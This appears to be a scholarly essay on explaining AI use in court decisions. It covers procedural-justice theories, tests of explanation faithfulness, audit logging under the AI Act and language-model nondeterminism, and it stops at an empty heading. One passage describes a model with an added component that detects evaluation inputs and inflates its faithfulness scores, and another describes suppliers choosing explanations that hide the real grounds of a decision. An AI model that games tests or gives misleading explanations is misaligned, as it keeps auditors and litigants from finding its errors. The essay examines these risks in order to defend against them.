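The main argument for faithful explanations is that unfaithful ones can mislead the people who rely on them. Barocas and colleagues, whom Metikoš and van Domselaar cite, warn that people who do not know a system's real reasoning may concentrate on parameters that barely affect the result. Babic and Cohen go further and see the usual explanations of opaque models as being of little use to anyone trying to correct an AI system's mistakes. The worst case is a profiling system that sorts litigants by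 ethnicity but comes with an official explanation that it has no bias. Such an explanation does more harm than none, because a lawyer who received no explanation would at least remain suspicious.

Edwards and Veale raised an objection they call the "transparency fallacy". Most litigants and their lawyers are not computer scientists, so Dorn may have no idea what to do with even a perfectly faithful account of his score. A right that only experts can use could also let courts claim that the public is monitoring the software when nobody is.

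The objection is a good reason not to leave all the checking to individuals, but not every defendant needs the skill. If one lawyer, journalist or campaign group shows that the postcode matters, later defendants can cite the finding. Courts can also choose who bears the burden of checking. The interviewee in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in court* (2026), an interview about judicial AI, would rather see courts use it against a large company suspected of fraud than in a social welfare case, because examining even an explainable system takes time, knowledge and money.

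Ravelo Franco, Sarmiento Erazo and Sanabria Moyano (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial, opacidad algorítmica y decisiones judiciales*, discuss another objection, raised by the philosopher Will Fleisher. He thinks it is a mistake to require an explanation to reproduce the underlying algorithm. Scientists explain gases and planets with idealised models that leave out a great deal. In Fleisher's view, an explanation of an AI system can do the same, provided it identifies the causal patterns that matter and enables people to understand, review or challenge the result.

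Fleisher's argument rules out the demand that stated criteria cover every input, but not the demand that they include the main ones. A sentence that named the postcode and the missed hearings but left out thirty minor inputs would be a good idealisation of Dorn's tool. The statement "Main reason: two missed hearings" leaves out the postcode, which moved the score most. Ravelo Franco and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown such idealisations to be reliable enough for the complex cases that courts handle.

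### What contesting a decision is for

People who disagree about faithfulness often disagree more fundamentally about why a litigant should be able to contest a decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar examine what four theories of procedural justice would each require from an explanation of judicial AI. Under all four, specific explanations are better than general ones, at least for a litigant contesting her own case, but the theories differ on whether an explanation must be faithful.

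The utilitarian account, taken mainly from the law-and-economics scholar Richard Posner, treats a procedure as a cost to society. On this account, courts should minimize the sum of direct costs, such as salaries and software, and error costs, such as the harm from wrongful detention. A duty to explain is worthwhile if it lowers error costs by more than it raises direct costs. To use invented figures, suppose a court handles 10,000 bail cases a year, each explanation costs €30, and each wrongful detention costs society €15,000. The explanations would cost €300,000 a year, so they would have to prevent more than 20 wrongful detentions a year to be worthwhile. Unfaithful explanations would cost almost as much to write but would prevent very few wrongful detentions.

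So a utilitarian has a reason to want faithful explanations only when they increase overall welfare. She may drop explanations for traffic fines, and she may accept an opaque tool that makes mistakes if it saves judges enough time. Aastrup Munch and colleagues object that many small decisions can add up to a large effect. A deeper objection is that Dorn seems to have a claim to a fair hearing regardless of its effect on overall welfare. The interviewee in the University of Amsterdam piece accepts that society must be able to afford justice, but insists that people have a right to be heard in court whether or not it is financially viable.

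Ronald Dworkin starts from the claim that a person whose case is legally sound is entitled to win it, even if society as a whole loses by the result. A wrong judgment does that person a moral harm, which a court may not trade against savings elsewhere. But because a society also has to pay for hospitals and schools, Dworkin left the level of spending on accuracy to democratic decision and did not conclude that everyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible. Applied to AI, his account favours faithful explanations because litigants need them to find errors.

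But the same concern with correct results can also be a reason not to require faithfulness. The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to use an interpretable model, and if that model predicts less accurately than an opaque one, more people receive wrong decisions. A Dworkinian would then have to prefer the opaque tool. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that this trade-off does not always arise. Cynthia Rudin has argued that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones for predicting reoffending, the case closest to Dorn's, although they may cost more to develop.

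Dignitarians think contesting a decision has value even when it doesn't change the outcome. Jeremy Waldron argues that a litigant is an autonomous and responsible person whom a court should inform and consult about how it establishes the facts and applies the law. On some versions of this account, being subject to a process one cannot understand is itself a harm, even if the software got the answer right. A litigant needs an explanation they can reason about. A plausible approximation can provide that, so dignity may not require full faithfulness. Zerilli's double-standard argument is relevant here. However, the court still must not invent an explanation.

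Critics call this procedural fetishism, meaning attachment to a procedure regardless of what it achieves. Dorn can debate his missed hearings and be treated courteously while the system continues to use postcode to raise scores in his district. Kaminski and Urban reply that procedural rights are valuable even though they don't solve every problem. Their reply would be stronger if the litigant knew that the explanation he was given was an approximation. It seems odd to honour a person's capacity to reason by giving him a guess and letting him believe it states the system's actual grounds. A court could avoid much of this problem by labelling the approximation as one, and a dignitarian has good reason to insist on the label.

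The relational account looks at how courts treat people as members of society. It draws on decades of research finding that people care about being treated fairly whether or not they win. Meyerson and Mackenzie, two of its main proponents, ask courts to be impartial, trustworthy and respectful, and to give litigants "voice", which means listening to them attentively even when nothing they say could change the outcome. On this account, an explanation must above all be understandable. Telling a benefits claimant that a neural network split her documents into tokens would leave her more excluded.

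The relational account does not require the stated criteria to match what the system did either. For Meyerson and Mackenzie, trustworthiness does not necessarily require honesty. People need to feel that the authorities care about them and want to be fair. A court could convey that with a kind, simple explanation that misdescribes the tool. The psychologist Robert MacCoun has warned that institutions can use the signs of a fair process to manipulate people.

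Metikoš and van Domselaar adopt a modified relational account. They keep its attention to real litigants, who differ in money, time and knowledge, and add that a litigant deserves an effective chance to correct errors. They therefore ask for explanations that are specific and faithful, with interpretable models where necessary. They fear that unfaithful explanations become "procedural sedatives".

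Their demand for faithfulness comes from their added concern with errors, which they take from the accounts they reject as incomplete. I object only because this also gives them the Dworkinian's problem. They are prepared to accept a somewhat less accurate tool, which may lead to wrong decisions for other litigants. They answer that effective challenges by litigants may improve decisions by more than the simpler model worsens them. This is plausible for Dorn, whose lawyer would have spotted the postcode at once, but they offer no measurements to support it.

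### An experiment on trust and appeals

Researchers at UCD Michael Smurfit Graduate Business School and Trinity College Dublin have tested part of the relational account. According to the UCD Smurfit School press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

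Explaining how the AI worked and explaining how it reached its recommendation both raised trust. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with the first kind of explanation and to 4.33 with the second. Of the factors linking explanations to trust, feeling respected was the strongest, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship.

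The release's title is somewhat stronger than these numbers justify. Emotional trust stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, and the average participant still leaned towards appealing. People who imagine losing a case may also behave differently from people who have lost one.

The comparison that matters for the dispute over faithfulness is between accurate and inaccurate explanations. The release describes groups that differed in whether they received an explanation and what kind, but it mentions no variation in accuracy. The result therefore can't show that people trust a true explanation more than a false one, or that they can tell them apart. It also can't show whether the explanations discouraged hopeless appeals or good ones. If a false explanation reassures people just as well, Dorn could read the line under his score and decide against an appeal he would have won.

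### Asking the judge for two explanations

One option European legal scholars are discussing is to extend the judge's duty to give reasons. A judge who used AI would have to provide a "pragmatic" explanation and a technical one. In the pragmatic explanation, she would disclose whether and how she used a system, at what stage, how much of its output she adopted and what part it played in her final judgment. The technical explanation would describe the system's logic and inner workings.

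Dorn's judge might write that she saw the score before she read the file, that it made her more confident about detention, and that the drafting assistant proposed two paragraphs that she edited. Someone who regards a judgment as a public justification could welcome this, because her reliance on the tool could then be challenged on appeal along with her other reasons. It would also remove the temptation to leave the score out. The technical explanation would help the lawyer who suspects that the postcode affected the score.

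The technical half is much harder to provide. A judge can roughly describe what she did herself, but she knows about the tool only what the supplier has told her. If she copies the supplier's leaflet into her judgment, she gives a court's authority to an untested statement. The extra writing would also use up some of the time the software was supposed to save, and busy judges would probably fall back on standard paragraphs. A court could reduce the burden by having independent experts write and test one technical account of each tool for judges to refer to. Where no such account exists, the judge has a good reason to give the score no weight.

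### Suspending use until a standard exists

Ravelo Franco and colleagues propose a precautionary moratorium on AI in judicial decisions until there is a validated standard of explainability. Working groups from the judiciary, universities, professional associations and developers would decide which explanations are sufficient, how to evaluate them and how to audit the systems.

Their argument starts from the right to understand and challenge a decision, relying on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in *Maldonado Ordóñez v. Guatemala* (2016). A person who cannot find out which information mattered, why it mattered and how it contributed to the result cannot effectively dispute it. Current explanation methods, they argue, produce idealised models that do not faithfully reproduce what caused a system's output. So they borrow the precautionary principle from environmental law, which lets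 authorities act against a serious danger before the science is certain. In ruling C-293 of 2002, Colombia's Constitutional Court required, among other things, a danger of grave and irreversible damage and some scientific evidence of it, even if inconclusive. Dorn's months in custody could not be undone even if an appeal corrected the judgment.

The evidence behind the proposal is mostly conceptual. Ravelo Franco and colleagues searched a database for "opacity" and "AI" together with the name Burrell, the author of a well-known classification of opacity. This left them with 144 articles, and they reviewed the most relevant. Such a search works well for finding theories of why AI is hard to understand, but it is a poor way to learn how well a particular court tool can be tested.

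Ravelo Franco and colleagues also discuss a rival position from Kumar and colleagues, who accept some opacity if a system is reasonably intelligible to technical experts, outside auditors can verify its reliability, and institutions keep effective control of it. Kumar and colleagues were writing about affective computing, software that deals with human emotions, and a court has duties towards litigants that most users of such software do not have. Ravelo Franco and colleagues reply that reliability is not enough where people must be able to scrutinise and contradict a decision. Dorn might learn from an auditor's certificate that the tool is right 80% of the time, but he would still not know why it gave him an 8.

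However, a moratorium can also do irreversible harm if a backlog makes defendants wait longer for hearings. The case for one depends largely on what it would cover. Ravelo Franco and colleagues sometimes write about automated decisions and sometimes about AI in the judicial sphere generally, and they accept that the precautionary principle need not apply to decisions that have little effect on fundamental rights. On their grounds, a ban on risk scores in bail hearings is easier to defend than a ban on software that sorts files.

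Neural networks might also never meet the condition for ending the moratorium. Ravelo Franco and colleagues describe opacity as a structural feature of current systems that gradual improvements will not remove. If they are right, the moratorium would become a permanent ban on neural networks. They cite a 2018 decision of France's Constitutional Council that suggests a way to limit this. By their account, the decision prevents public authorities from leaving individual decisions entirely to self-learning algorithms, but allows algorithms whose rules people have set. A similar moratorium could spare INACIA's fixed rules on urgency while suspending the parts that depend on a language model's judgment. The working groups would still have to decide what test an explanation must pass, which the proposal leaves to them.

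## Turning a stated criterion into a testable claim

Choosing a test for an explanation requires first settling what the explanation claims. Suppose the court replaces Dorn's risk tool with a simpler program, which refuses release if the defendant has a pending charge or has missed at least two hearings. Dorn meets both conditions. His notice reads "Refusal based on: pending charge". His lawyer, the prosecutor and the supplier could each test that line fairly and reach different results, because "based on" has at least five meanings.

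### Five readings of "based on"

| Reading | Test | Result for Dorn |
|---|---|---|
| The program used the charge at all | Change the charge in many defendants' files, leave the rest alone and look for any changed result | True: a defendant with no missed hearings goes free once the charge is gone |
| The charge was enough | Keep the charge and vary everything else in Dorn's file | True: the program refuses every time |
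| The charge was necessary | Remove the charge and keep everything else | False: the missed hearings still lead to refusal |
| The charge weighed most | Measure the effect of each factor and compare | Undecided: removing either factor alone changes nothing, so they tie at zero |
| Nothing else mattered | Vary everything else, with the charge in place and again without it | False: once the charge is gone, the missed hearings decide the result |

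If changing the charge changes even one result, that proves the program uses the charge. An unchanged result proves much less, because other facts may already decide the outcome in the files the tester picked. One counterexample refutes the claim that "nothing else mattered", but only a complete set of runs could prove it. The run that took Dorn's original risk score from 8 to 5 therefore showed that his missed hearings were not the only thing that mattered, but not how much they contributed. The test for necessity is the ordinary counterfactual test, and the authority swap applies it to a cited law or precedent.

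American judges have had to choose between two of these readings. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to notify a consumer when it takes an adverse action "based in whole or in part on" a credit report. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), a case about the rates that insurers offer new customers, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the report must be a necessary condition of the higher rate. A customer who would have paid the same anyway gains nothing by challenging the report, so the majority saw no point in notifying him. Justice Stevens disagreed. He thought it was enough that the company had reviewed the report, because he gave more weight to the company's conduct than to what it might have done otherwise.

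The statute does not concern bail, but the same disagreement arises here. On the majority's reading, the program based its refusal of Dorn on neither the charge nor the missed hearings, because he would have stayed in custody if either one alone had been removed. Stevens's reading avoids that odd result, but it would also let a supplier honestly list every field the program opens.

His reading also needs different evidence. A programmer might have written the program to check for a pending charge first and stop if it found one. It would then never have read Dorn's missed hearings, and the notice would describe the computation accurately. If the program checked for missed hearings first, it would never have reached the charge. Both versions give the same answer for every possible defendant, so somebody has to read the code or a log of the run to tell which one was used.

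### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two common measures of whether the stated factors are "enough" and "necessary" come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues for language software that marks the passages behind its answers. Here x is the full input, and s(x) is the score the model gives to the output in question, such as the probability of refusal. The tester runs the model again on the stated factors alone, and then on everything except them.

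sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the stated factors)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the stated factors)

Both figures measure how far the score falls. If the decision depends on the stated factors, the score should hardly fall when the tester keeps only those factors, so a faithful explanation has a low sufficiency figure, despite the name. It also has a high comprehensiveness figure, because the score should fall a long way when she removes them. Suppose a model gives refusal a probability of 0.90 on the whole file, 0.85 on the stated factors alone and 0.30 without them. Sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60, both good results. A negative comprehensiveness figure would mean that the model was more confident without the stated factors.

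Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores have no pass mark, so they need to be compared with what chance produces. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared the words that LIME picked out with words in random order. LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and the random order scored 0.058. On sufficiency, where lower is better, LIME scored 0.093 and the random order scored 0.330. They also called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

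For Dorn's program, let s be 1 for refusal and 0 for release, so that s(x) = 1. If the tester keeps only the pending charge, the program still refuses, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0. If she removes only the charge, the missed hearings remain and the program still refuses, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0. Zero is the best possible result on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness. An auditor who reported only one of the two could therefore call the notice perfect or worthless, depending on which she chose, without making a calculation error.

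If the rule uses "and" instead of "or", the program refuses only defendants who have both a pending charge and two missed hearings. It then releases Dorn whether it is given only the charge or everything except the charge. Both measures now equal 1, which is the worst result for sufficiency and the best for comprehensiveness.

A notice that listed both factors would get the ideal scores under either program, 0 on sufficiency and 1 on comprehensiveness. Dorn still could not tell from these scores whether he faces the "and" program, where he can win by disproving either factor, or the "or" program, where he has to disprove both.

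### When each of two reasons is enough

A decision is overdetermined when it has several independent reasons, each enough by itself. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies how language models explain such decisions to people whose requests a rule system has denied. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States with assets above the $100,000 limit and a suitable home of its own. Either fact bars admission under the rules, but the language model Gemma-4-12B tells the family only about the assets. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

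Arunkumar V tests each explanation by checking whether some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision while the request stays the same. An explanation passes only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the decision. One reason is therefore enough only if it shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven rule systems he examined, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons had no single correct reason that passed this test. The exception was a set of access rules modelled on GitHub, where all the reasons involved the same role membership.

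He then scored 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. Where a denial had several reasons, whether an explanation gave a true reason did not help predict whether acting on it could work. This measure scored 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. For the smaller open models, it scored 0.93 where the denial had only one reason. A second language model scored only 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct, but 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed. Telling the models to name every rule behind the denial helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve.

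These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not show how often real applicants, let alone defendants, are refused for several reasons that would each be enough alone. The study also concerns recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability, which they define as having enough information to demand that somebody revoke a past decision. Dorn wants contestability, but independent reasons are a problem for him too, because the program could still refuse release even if his lawyer proved that the pending charge belongs to another man.

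A tester who removes factors one at a time will miss this. She also has to remove them in combination, and ten factors have 1,023 combinations. It is sensible to start by removing all the stated factors together, then to also remove any other fact that the law would treat as a ground for refusal on its own.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Overdetermined decisions are an extreme case of a wider problem. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) built a model with four yes-or-no factors. It returns a score of 20 for an input that has all four. They compared three explanations of that score, each of which gives every factor a number for its importance. The two highest-ranked factors serve as the stated criteria.

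Infidelity, used alongside sufficiency and comprehensiveness, is the average squared difference between the score changes predicted from the explanation's numbers and the actual changes. In this example, the tester removes one factor at a time, and the score drops by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Two highest-ranked factors | Infidelity (low is faithful) | Sufficiency (low is faithful) | Comprehensiveness (high is faithful) |
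|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is best on one measure. The top-row explanation has zero infidelity because it reports the four single drops exactly, but it is the worst on sufficiency because factors 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. The bottom-row explanation has the best comprehensiveness because removing factors 3 and 4 leaves only factors 1 and 2, which lowers the score by 19.

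Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three choices inside any measure. The comparisons are the altered inputs to run, the assessment is the model response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation is the rule for turning many runs into one figure, such as an average or a correlation. They rebuilt eight published measures from these parts. Some test whether the explanation's numbers track the changes in the score. Others test whether disturbing the named factors moves the score, or whether keeping them preserves it.

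They conclude that better instruments would not end the disagreement, because the explanations are incomplete. A bare list of factors does not show whether the factors were necessary or sufficient. An evaluator has to choose a reading and justify it from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose. That seems right for a court, where the purpose is usually to let someone challenge a decision. However, their analysis covers only explanations that list or weigh the factors behind a single output.

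The case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the "principal reasons", and under the official interpretation these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference profile of someone the bank would approve. Their method switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's own, in every possible order. Each factor's share of the difference in score is its average effect over all those orders, known as its Shapley value. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

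The choice of reference profile remains open. The researchers' illustration used a favourable applicant, at the 75th percentile on each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of qualifying. In a similar dispute in Safeco, the government wanted to compare a customer's rate with the one he would have got with the best possible credit score. The majority rejected this, fearing that nearly everyone would then receive a notice and that notices would "go the way of junk mail". It chose instead the rate the applicant would have received if the company had ignored his credit score, a baseline restated in the Ninth Circuit's *Spano v. Safeco Corp* (2008). For Dorn, a comparison with a defendant who only narrowly qualified for release would show more clearly what decided the outcome, because a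 comparison with someone who has a spotless record would make every flaw look like a reason.

It is harder to decide how to treat joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method gives each factor in the pair 2 of the 4 joint points, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

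Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix that example but fail on Dorn's. When two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so both rank as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not offer a rule to replace the Shapley method. For a litigant looking for errors, the safest notice would list all four factors and show which act together.

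### When the explainer is the opponent

A supplier makes similar choices when it writes the explanation, and may prefer some results to others. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on this conflict of interest. Everyone wants an informative explanation when engineers debug their own model, but a party explaining a loan refusal or bail decision to someone who wants to contest it would rather give an account that nobody can attack.

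They criticize post-hoc explanation, which means applying a method such as LIME after an opaque model has produced its output. They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for an output, so nobody can show that the explainer has departed from it. The explainer can choose the method and its settings. On a standard set of German credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. The explainer can also choose among models that perform about equally well. Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their explanations differed for a case on which they agreed. Some methods also let the explainer choose which people to compare the person with. In a toy example, comparing the person with the whole data set instead of their own group moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

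To check such an explanation, an outside examiner must at least be able to run the system. But Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanation and test the system directly for discrimination or other faults. A legislator who does not want to leave this discretion to the system's owner should forbid opaque models and favour interpretable ones.

The argument is strongest against importance charts and weaker against a definite statement such as "The postcode cannot affect the score". That statement is true or false of a given tool, and one run can refute it, whatever method the supplier prefers. The advice to ignore the explanation also goes too far for a litigant. Dorn's lawyer needs the supplier's line under the score because she wants to show the appeal court a mismatch between that line and the tool's behaviour.

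Later work by some of the same researchers has mostly strengthened the case. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) considered an auditor, or a group of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. They found that this could take an impractically large number of queries, especially when the system has many input features. In such settings, users who get only a decision and an explanation for each case cannot verify that the explanations are not made up.

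Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) gave the objection a mathematical form in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. Many possible models would give Dorn an 8. They call an explanation informative if the set of models that fit both the score and the explanation is less complex than the set that fit the score alone. They proved that several popular methods, including counterfactual explanations, fail this test unless the recipient already knows something about the model, such as that it is a shallow decision tree or that its output cannot change abruptly. A provider can also make an explanation informative by attesting that it holds for all cases in a region around the person's own. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine that these methods would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act.

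This standard concerns knowledge of the whole model, and a litigant may need far less. Knowing that a different address would have lowered his score gives Dorn a ground of appeal, even though he still doesn't understand most of the tool.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) notes that a litigant who disputes a LIME chart is disputing a different system's approximation of the model.

Huang and Grote partly answer Bordt and colleagues. Huang and Grote accept that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation, but propose letting the affected person test a limited number of her own counterfactuals on the model. The supplier would then no longer choose which variations to report. Dorn could try the other address himself, but he would still need advice on how to use his queries. With the simple "or" program, he might remove only the charge, then only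 a missed hearing, be refused both times and wrongly conclude that neither fact mattered.

Direct testing also has a weakness, because a supplier can prepare a system for the test. Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness both use inputs with parts removed, which look different from ordinary files. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a model with an added component that detects such inputs and changes the model's response to them. On reports of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness score for randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's score on its task stayed at 58.2. A supplier could therefore improve its faithfulness scores without changing any real decisions.

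### What an auditor should fix before testing

An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can obtain almost any verdict, even without meaning to. Before the first run she should write down:

- the exact sentence under test, who wrote it, and which of the five readings she will hold it to;
- the output that has to change, since a score can drop from 8 to 7 while the label "high risk" and the refusal stay the same;
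- the version and settings of the system, and the number of repeat runs if the same input can produce different answers;
- what she will put in place of a factor she removes, such as a blank, an average, or the value for a defendant who only just obtained release;
- which factors she will change together, including any that might each be enough alone, and which linked facts must change with them (a new postcode may also mean a new distance from the courthouse);
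- how large a change counts, and whether one counterexample settles the question or only an average over many cases does;
- who selects the test cases, and how she will keep them realistic enough that the system cannot single them out.

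## Getting the records and access that a check needs

An auditor who has chosen her method still needs the system and case file as they were at the time of the decision. Suppose Dorn's appeal comes up eight months after the bail hearing. By then the supplier has updated the risk tool twice, the drafting assistant runs on a newer language model, and the clerk has corrected an entry in the case file. If nobody saved the earlier versions, the auditor can only run today's system on today's file, and the result may differ from how the system treated Dorn at the time.

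### What a court has to keep

Checking a risk tool with a fixed formula requires only the version, a working copy of it, and the values the clerk entered. Checking a language model requires more records because more things influence its output. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological log in which any later alteration leaves a trace. In one of its invented scenarios, which resembles Dorn's case, an assistant drafts notes for doctors, who may accept, edit or overwrite them. Investigators later want to know whether the drafts led to missed follow-ups. They would need the model version, the prompt templates, the settings and some measure of how much the doctors changed. Ojewale and colleagues say that organisations often scatter such details across supplier documents, configuration files and emails.

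For a court's drafting assistant, the list looks roughly like this.

| Record | What it would settle in Dorn's case |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the auditor is testing the model that wrote his two paragraphs |
| Full prompt, including the supplier's standing instructions | Whether somebody had told the model to favour detention or to cite article 12 |
| Case file as the system received it | Whether the model saw his hospital record or only "missed two hearings" |
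| Retrieved documents, in order | Whether the model had the text of article 12, or earlier rulings that favoured release |
| Settings | How much chance entered the wording, and whether a length limit cut off the defence's submissions |
| Raw output | What the model proposed before anyone touched it |
| The judge's edits, with times | Which reasons she added, removed or left alone |

Courts can easily miss the standing instructions because many products add them to whatever the clerk types, which leaves the clerk's own copy of the prompt incomplete.

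Records may also omit which version of a model was used. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade written answers, the researchers sent their requests to "jev-latest", a name that normally points to the model's current version. They did not log which version answered in the main runs, but they could largely fill the gap because they had logged 2,250 other requests on the same day, all answered by one version. A court that discovers such a gap eight months later would not have similar logs to rely on.

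No single organisation holds all of these records. The court has the judge's edits, the supplier has the standing instructions, and a cloud company may run the model. The court therefore needs to settle in the purchase contract who keeps which records and for how long. Ojewale and colleagues offer free software to show that logging is feasible, but that isn't evidence that any court does it. The log will also contain whatever was in the case file, so the court has to protect it as carefully as the file itself.

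### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, including courts. Other EU or national law may set a different period.

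These duties are less useful to Dorn than they sound. Article 12 describes the events to be logged by their purpose, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after sale. It sets a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people at a distance by their bodies or faces. A supplier of drafting software could log times, users and error messages, save no prompts, and argue that this was enough. The six months may also run out before an appeal court opens the file.

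Under the Act's current timetable, these duties apply to court tools only from December 2027, with the longer exemption for unchanged tools already in use. Until then, a litigant depends on national rules, the contract or the court's own practices. Her lawyer should ask the court to preserve the records as soon as she learns that it used AI.

### Why the same file can produce a different answer

Even with complete records, a rerun may not reproduce the output. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a list of candidates, each with a probability. A setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable candidate, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

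In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes 1,000 runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 fragments of text, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

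The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. When two candidate words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. Dorn's two paragraphs could therefore depend on how many other clerks were using the server that morning. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the processors can also affect the output.

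Repeating the same question to a model can change the result of a case, as well as harmless details such as the wording of a birthplace. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, changed the names and summarised the facts and arguments. They then asked three language models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

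Those models date from 2024 and the questions were hard by design, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems in routine cases. More troubling, a legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound legal analysis in them. The model had weighed the arguments differently in each answer. A litigant could therefore lose on one run and win on the next, with equally respectable reasons each time.

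More recent measurements suggest that the problem persists. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a language model extracted the legal issues and citations from 50 court judgments twice, at temperature zero and with the random element fixed. The two runs scored 78.3% for agreement on the issues and, within matching issues, 73.2% for agreement on the citations, where 100% means identical lists. Part of the disagreement on citations came from invented references, which the researchers' software later filters out.

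The instability seems to be concentrated in close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a model choose the better of two chatbot answers for 50 prompts, ten times each. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten prompts, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which deliberately compared two closely matched chatbots, found that 21.2% of individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun. Grading chatbots is very different from deciding bail, but the cases people appeal are often close calls too.

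A language model can give different results on the same file, which affects every test of it. Suppose the drafting assistant proposes detention in 90% of runs on Dorn's file, whichever article the clerk supplies. An auditor who runs the file once with article 12 and once with another article will get two different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and could easily attribute the difference to the article. So she should first rerun the unchanged file many times, then check whether swapping the article changes the result more often than repetition alone does.

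Thinking Machines also wrote a version of the arithmetic that keeps the order of additions fixed, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. This version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test on a smaller model. A court that runs its own server could accept that delay, at least for audits. A court that rents a model over the internet usually has to take what the provider offers. Either way, the court has to save the raw output the day the model produces it, because later runs can only show what the model tends to write.

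### What one explanation can reveal

Suppose the records exist but Dorn receives only his score and the line "Main reason: two missed hearings". Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare people in his position to a man turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer rejects him because of his skin colour but tells him it is because of his white shoes. The man can see that his shoes are white, but not whether other people in white shoes got in.

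A person who receives one explanation can check whether the facts in it are true of her and whether it fits the result. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that these two checks can never expose a false explanation of a yes-or-no decision, even when the system's owner gives it deliberately to hide a factor. Among all possible rules that ignore that factor, each one that would refuse her has an opposite that would accept her, so exactly half give the result she received. Some rule that ignores the factor therefore always fits her case, and nothing in her single explanation can show that the system used a different one.

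Dorn's line passes both checks, because he missed two hearings and missed hearings suggest a high risk. He needs information about other cases, so a better education in statistics would not help him.

### What repeated queries can reveal

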